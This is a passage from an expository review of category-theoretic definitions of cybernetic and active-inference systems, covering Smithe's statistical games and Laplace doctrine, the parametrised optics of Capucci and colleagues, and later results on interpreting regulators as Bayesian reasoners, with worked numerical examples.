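Smithe omits the proofs, saying they will appear in a later paper. The conference slides sketch the dynamics for both frameworks, but put "Theorem" in quotation marks for the autoencoders. They also list as a conjecture that open cybernetic systems form a category, meaning that plugging two together gives a third. In the paper, Smithe makes this part of the definition of a *category* of cybernetic systems, and also requires the best fixed point of the whole to project onto the best fixed points of its parts. The theorems would therefore have to prove that systems compose this way in each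 framework.

Even a complete proof would show less than it seems to, because the definition is so easy to satisfy. A neural network trained by gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution and still satisfy it, as long as some best setting of the network's parameters exists and training would not move them away from that setting. The gradient-descent sketches in the slides are better evidence that these systems do what Smithe describes, since they at least show which way the systems move.

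### Limits that Smithe acknowledged

Smithe calls the definitions preliminary and lists several restrictions. One is that the contexts are stationary, so neither the prior nor the environment's channel changes over time. He remarks that, for this reason, adaptive systems in physical environments generally don't realise static games, although treating them as if they did can be useful over short intervals. This is a significant limitation because the paper starts from living things, which are adaptive systems of this kind.

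He also mainly considers single systems and leaves interacting ones to future work. The restriction matters because in many games the best strategy depends on what the other player is doing. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so no pair of definite choices is best for both. A fitness function that gives each pair of strategies a single score can't represent this.

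The paper summarises the cybernetic condition in a diagram that Smithe says is "in general ill-defined", because he requires no function from the game's strategies to the dynamical ones. He also requires no relation between the best responses of the two games.

The composition of the dynamical systems has a separate flaw. In the published paper, Smithe gives each type an identity system and says that combining it with another system changes nothing. But this identity system stores its input and outputs it one step later, so adding it delays the signal. Smithe had already noted in the August 2020 slides that composition "isn't unital", the technical name for this failure, and had begun sketching a replacement. The paper keeps the old construction, but he adds at the end that he now finds the definitions of dynamical realisation and cybernetic system much less elegant than they could be.

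Later in 2021, Smithe wrote more bluntly in *Polynomial Life* that the notion of dynamical realisation "was ill-defined" and that the notion of action was "overly abstract".

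## Later definitions of a cybernetic system

In *Polynomial Life*, Smithe aimed to correct both faults he had found in his earlier definition. He kept the Bayesian lenses and replaced most of what he had built on them.

### Scoring a lens directly

A statistical game is now a Bayesian lens plus a function that scores it in a context. The definition no longer includes strategies, a best response function or a fitness landscape. When two games are composed in sequence, each gets its own context. The second game's context contains the prior pushed forward through the first game, and the first game's context contains an environment that includes the second. Smithe then adds the two scores.

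The sum can be larger than the divergence of the final answer. In the damp alarm example, each lens's score is the divergence of its answer from the exact posterior. If the person interpreting the alarm wrongly starts from a 0.5 probability of wet ground, their belief in wet ground after an alarm is 0.889 when it should be 0.738, a divergence of 0.070. The step from ground to rain is exact and adds nothing, so the sum is 0.070. But their final belief about rain is 0.618 when it should be 0.518, a divergence of only 0.021. The sum is larger because it also counts their error about the ground, which the composite lens's answer leaves out.

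In his thesis, Smithe redefines composition so that the scores add up. His "copy-composition" keeps a copy of the middle value instead of summing over it. The alarm chain therefore returns a joint belief about the rain and the ground, with a divergence of 0.070 from the exact one. Smithe had planned to submit the thesis in December 2022 but delayed it to rework the statistical games. He still wasn't satisfied, and writes in the last chapter that the extra outputs bring substantial complexity "that is never repaid".

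### Boundaries and action

*Polynomial Life* also makes action more concrete. Smithe describes a system's boundary by a polynomial functor, which you can read as a list of the system's possible configurations and the signals it can receive in each. One of his examples is a hedgehog that protects its belly by rolling into a ball. Suppose an unrolled hedgehog can feel a touch on its back, a touch on its belly or nothing, and a rolled-up one can feel only a touch on its back or nothing. The polynomial is then y³ + y², with one term for each configuration and the number of possible signals as the exponent.

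A map between polynomials describes how parts make up a whole. It determines the whole's configuration from the parts' configurations and passes incoming signals back to the parts, so it is another kind of lens. Smithe uses these maps to build a model of a corporation from models of its employees.

Each system has a model that predicts its own configuration as well as its signals, and it acts by drawing a configuration from that prediction and adopting it. The goal is still a strong prior. Smithe warns that if the prior is too precise, the system will stop updating its beliefs and its actions will no longer depend on the outside world. For example, someone who expects 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.1, and reads 15 on a thermometer with a standard deviation of 1, should conclude that the room is at 19.95 degrees, and so has little reason to turn up the heating. The revision therefore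 doesn't answer the objection that wanting something differs from expecting it.

### Doctrines and cilia

Smithe replaces dynamical realisation with an "approximate inference doctrine". This is a functor that translates statistical games into dynamical systems, so translating a composite game must give the same result as translating its parts and connecting them. A doctrine must apply one rule to a whole class of games, whereas *Cyber Kittens* allowed each system its own convenient projection and so included systems that never improve.

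The definition in *Polynomial Life* doesn't require the resulting systems to reduce their loss. Smithe writes only that they "typically" implement an optimisation process, and the wording doesn't exclude a rule that ignores the loss function. Whether the systems improve depends on the particular doctrine.

The thesis works out one doctrine in detail, the Laplace doctrine, which covers predictive coding with Gaussian noise. This doctrine translates games into dynamical systems that control lenses, called "cilia" after the ciliary muscles of the eye. The internal state of a cilium selects a whole Bayesian lens. The cilium then takes in a prior and an observation, and updates its state. The identity cilium stores nothing and outputs the identity lens, so it causes no delay, unlike the identity systems in *Cyber Kittens*.

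Consider the earlier example, in which a hidden quantity z has the prior N(0, 1), the noise has variance 1 and the observed value is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the Laplace doctrine gives

z ← z + 0.1(2 − z) − 0.1z

This is the same gradient descent as before, split into two prediction errors. The first compares the observation with the estimate, and the second compares the estimate with the prior. Now add a level, so that x has the prior N(0, 1), y has the distribution N(x, 1), and the observation has the distribution N(y, 1) and turns out to be 3. Following the slope of the combined cost gives

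x ← x + 0.1(y − x) − 0.1x

y ← y + 0.1(3 − y) − 0.1(y − x)

The estimates settle at x = 1 and y = 2, which are the exact posterior means. Each level uses only the two errors next to it, as in predictive coding. Smithe proves that connecting the cilia for the separate levels gives the cilium for the whole chain, so modellers don't have to rederive the equations for every hierarchy. The construction needs copy-composition in places where the rest of the thesis uses ordinary composition, a mismatch he notes but does not resolve.

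I think this is the strongest result in the sequence, because it comes with a proof, whereas *Cyber Kittens* only stated theorems, and because the systems move in the right direction.

In the last chapter of his thesis, Smithe lists several things it leaves undone. His doctrines are "inherently perceptual", meaning the systems infer but do not act. Planning is also missing. Active inference usually combines an agent's goals and its scores for possible courses of action into a single prior, which he finds "unnecessarily crude". The generative models are static, although the systems that invert them change over time. When he extends the Laplace doctrine to systems that learn their forward channels, the synapses change on the same timescale as the neural activity, which he considers biologically implausible.

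### Agents as controllers

Smithe took up action again in *Structured Active Inference* (2024), an extended abstract he wrote at the VERSES Research Lab. An agent now has two parts, a generative model and a controller. The model takes in actions and puts out predicted observations, while the controller takes in observations and puts out actions. Plugged together, they form a closed system that the agent can run forward to predict what its actions will do. The controller's state is a probability distribution over the model's states, and it has two maps:

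- inference, which turns a belief and an observation into a new belief;
- the policy, which turns a belief and an observation into an action.

The definition specifies only what goes into and comes out of these maps, so a controller that never changes its beliefs and always turns the heating off would satisfy it. Smithe explains that active inference agents choose actions by minimising expected free energy, but he doesn't make this a condition.

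Because the boundary is a polynomial, the available actions can depend on the agent's situation, and a computer can check a policy before anyone runs it. For example, if a program has to open a file before reading it, a type-checker can reject the plan "read, then open". Smithe calls this a step towards safer artificial agents. But a plan to open a file and delete everything in it could also pass the type-checker. To rule out such plans, he proposes writing goals and safety constraints as logical statements and verifying policies against them. He only sketches this logic and does not use it to verify an agent.

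### Parametrised optics

In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021), Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues start from control instead of inference. They model a cybernetic system as a dynamical system that one or more agents steer.

Their first ingredient is the Para construction, which adds a parameter input to a map from X to Y, making it a map from P × X to Y, where P contains the possible parameter values. The composite of two such maps has both parameters. Applying the construction to optics gives a parametrised optic, in which a controller sets the parameter on the way forward and receives feedback on the way back.

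The simplest example is a neural network that multiplies its input by a single weight. Here the weight is 2, the input is 3, the target is 5, and the loss is half the squared error.

1. Going forward, the network outputs 2 × 3 = 6 and stores the weight and the input.
2. The loss is (6 − 5)² / 2 = 0.5, and its slope with respect to the output is 1.
3. Going backward, the network sends 1 × 2 = 2 to the input and 1 × 3 = 3 to the weight. An earlier layer could use the 2 as its own feedback.
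4. The controller, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, changes the weight to 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

With the new weight, the output is 5.1 and the loss is 0.005. The controller is itself a lens, which passes the weight forward unchanged and uses the feedback to compute a new one. You can replace the controller without changing the network. For example, a controller that used gradient ascent instead of descent would change the weight to 2.3 and increase the loss. Capucci and colleagues use both kinds of controller to describe generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Both networks receive the same training signal, but one uses gradient descent and the other uses gradient ascent.

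The learning version of Smithe's Laplace doctrine should make the same change to the weight, if the noise has variance 1 and the hidden value stays fixed. But the formula printed in the thesis has the wrong sign and gives 2.3. This looks like a slip, because Smithe defines the update to follow the negative gradient, and his formula for the hidden value has the right sign.

### Players with separate goals

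Players in game theory choose by comparing the outcomes of moves they could have made, so gradient descent describes them poorly. Capucci and colleagues instead model their choices with selection relations, which generalise selection functions. Given a function from moves to outcomes, a selection relation specifies which moves a player considers good. For a player who maximises payoff, these are the moves with the highest payoff.

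The "Nash product" combines two players by accepting a pair of moves if each player is satisfied given the other's move. In the prisoner's dilemma, it accepts only mutual defection. A single player who makes both decisions in the same game to maximise the total payoff chooses mutual cooperation. Smithe's rule of adding losses resembles the single-player version, so it suits the levels of a single brain better than it suits competing players.

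The definitions differ mainly in where they put the goal, the dynamics and the controller:

| | *Cyber Kittens* | Smithe's later work | Capucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A fitness function on strategies, plus a strong prior for action | A loss function on the lens, plus a strong prior for action; logical goals proposed in 2024 | An optimiser or selection relation attached to the parameters |
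| Change over time | A dynamical system matched to each game | A translation from games to dynamical systems | In the optimiser, if there is one |
| Controller and system | Not separate | Partly separate in the thesis, fully in 2024 | Separate from the start |

The clean separation is the main advantage of parametrised optics, and it makes them much more general, since nothing in them has to represent a belief. However, they leave out a good deal. In the network example, the new weight of 1.7 comes out of the parameter port, but nothing in the optic puts it back in for the next step. Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that the general structure lacks a feedback mechanism, which they call "central in cybernetics".

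They also remark in a footnote that agency belongs to the way you model a system, not to the system itself. In their mathematics, for example, multiplying 2 by 3 is the same operation whichever number you call the weight. The Para construction only rearranges the inputs to show which one a controller sets.

### The people involved

Capucci and colleagues don't cite *Cyber Kittens*. They credit earlier work on neural networks as composable "learners" and a 2019 proposal by David Dalrymple to treat learners and open games together. Capucci and his three coauthors were all at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, and Smithe knew the group well. He first visited Glasgow at the end of 2019, later moved there, and thanks Capucci, Gavranović and Hedges in his thesis. He also wrote the 2023 paper on Bayesian inference with Hedges and Dylan Braithwaite, and his 2024 abstract cites both *Cyber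 Kittens* and the Strathclyde paper.

In the thesis, Smithe describes the two approaches as "somehow perpendicular". The forward part of an open game runs from observations to actions, while the forward part of a statistical game predicts observations from their causes. But an open game also has strategies, which select a lens much as the state of a cilium does. Smithe hoped that reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, would help connect the two approaches. One standard method in reinforcement learning, working out the best plan backwards from the final step, has the form of an optic. In 2024, Hedges and Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto extended the optic treatment to several other reinforcement learning algorithms. The CyberCat Institute, with which Hedges is involved, works on the practical side, including software for building open games and checking their equilibria.

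### When a system counts as a reasoner

Smithe hoped for a canonical way to describe any adaptive system as playing a statistical game. Capucci has since worked with others on the related question of when you can interpret a physical system as a Bayesian reasoner. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work by some of the same researchers. The definition requires a map that assigns a belief to each state of the system, and a model of how hidden causes produce the system's inputs. Whenever an input changes the state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one Bayes' rule gives.

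For example, a counter might go up by one for each wet patch of ground and down by one for each dry patch. As before, a patch is wet with probability 0.9 if it has rained and 0.1 if it hasn't. If you interpret a count of n as odds of 9ⁿ / 4 on rain, then counts of 0, 1 and 2 stand for probabilities of 0.2, 0.69 and 0.95, as Bayes' rule requires. But you could also interpret the count as odds of 4 × 9ⁿ, which makes the starting belief 0.8. Both interpretations are consistent, so the counter alone doesn't determine which is correct.

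This test is much stricter than the one in *Cyber Kittens*, because the interpretation has to hold after every update, whereas the projection had to work only at a fixed point. Baltieri and colleagues then connect this kind of interpretation to the internal model principle in control theory, which states that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that counteracts a class of disturbances contains a model of their source. They show that such a model always yields an interpretation of this kind, though with sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. The resulting reasoner is simple, in that its beliefs change over time but don't depend on what it observes.

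Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general result that bears on Smithe's early argument that controlling something requires representing it. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. They show that every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently, and according to which its goal is always met.

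A thermostat shows how this works. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step with the heating on and cools by one degree with it off. The thermostat switches off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and any temperature from 19 to 21 is acceptable. Once the cycle is running, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the thermostat is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. You can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21. These beliefs update correctly, although the thermostat does not retain everything it has measured.

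A thermostat therefore has a model in this sense, but the sense is weak, because the theorem also covers a doorstop, which has one state and so one unchanging "belief". Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say it isn't necessarily a good idea to take such an interpretation seriously. A detective who eliminates suspects would have a far less trivial model.

Other recent work stays closer to active inference. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) describes agents with coalgebras, a general mathematics of systems that change state, and keeps the usual practice of expressing goals as priors over observations. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) cites Smithe's lenses and statistical games as a formalisation already under way, but doesn't build on them in any detail.

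The work on interpretation drops the games and loss functions. It requires an observer to choose where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it, which makes Smithe's hope for one canonical description look harder to fulfil. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might remove the observer by studying every possible choice at once, and they think category theory would be well suited to this.
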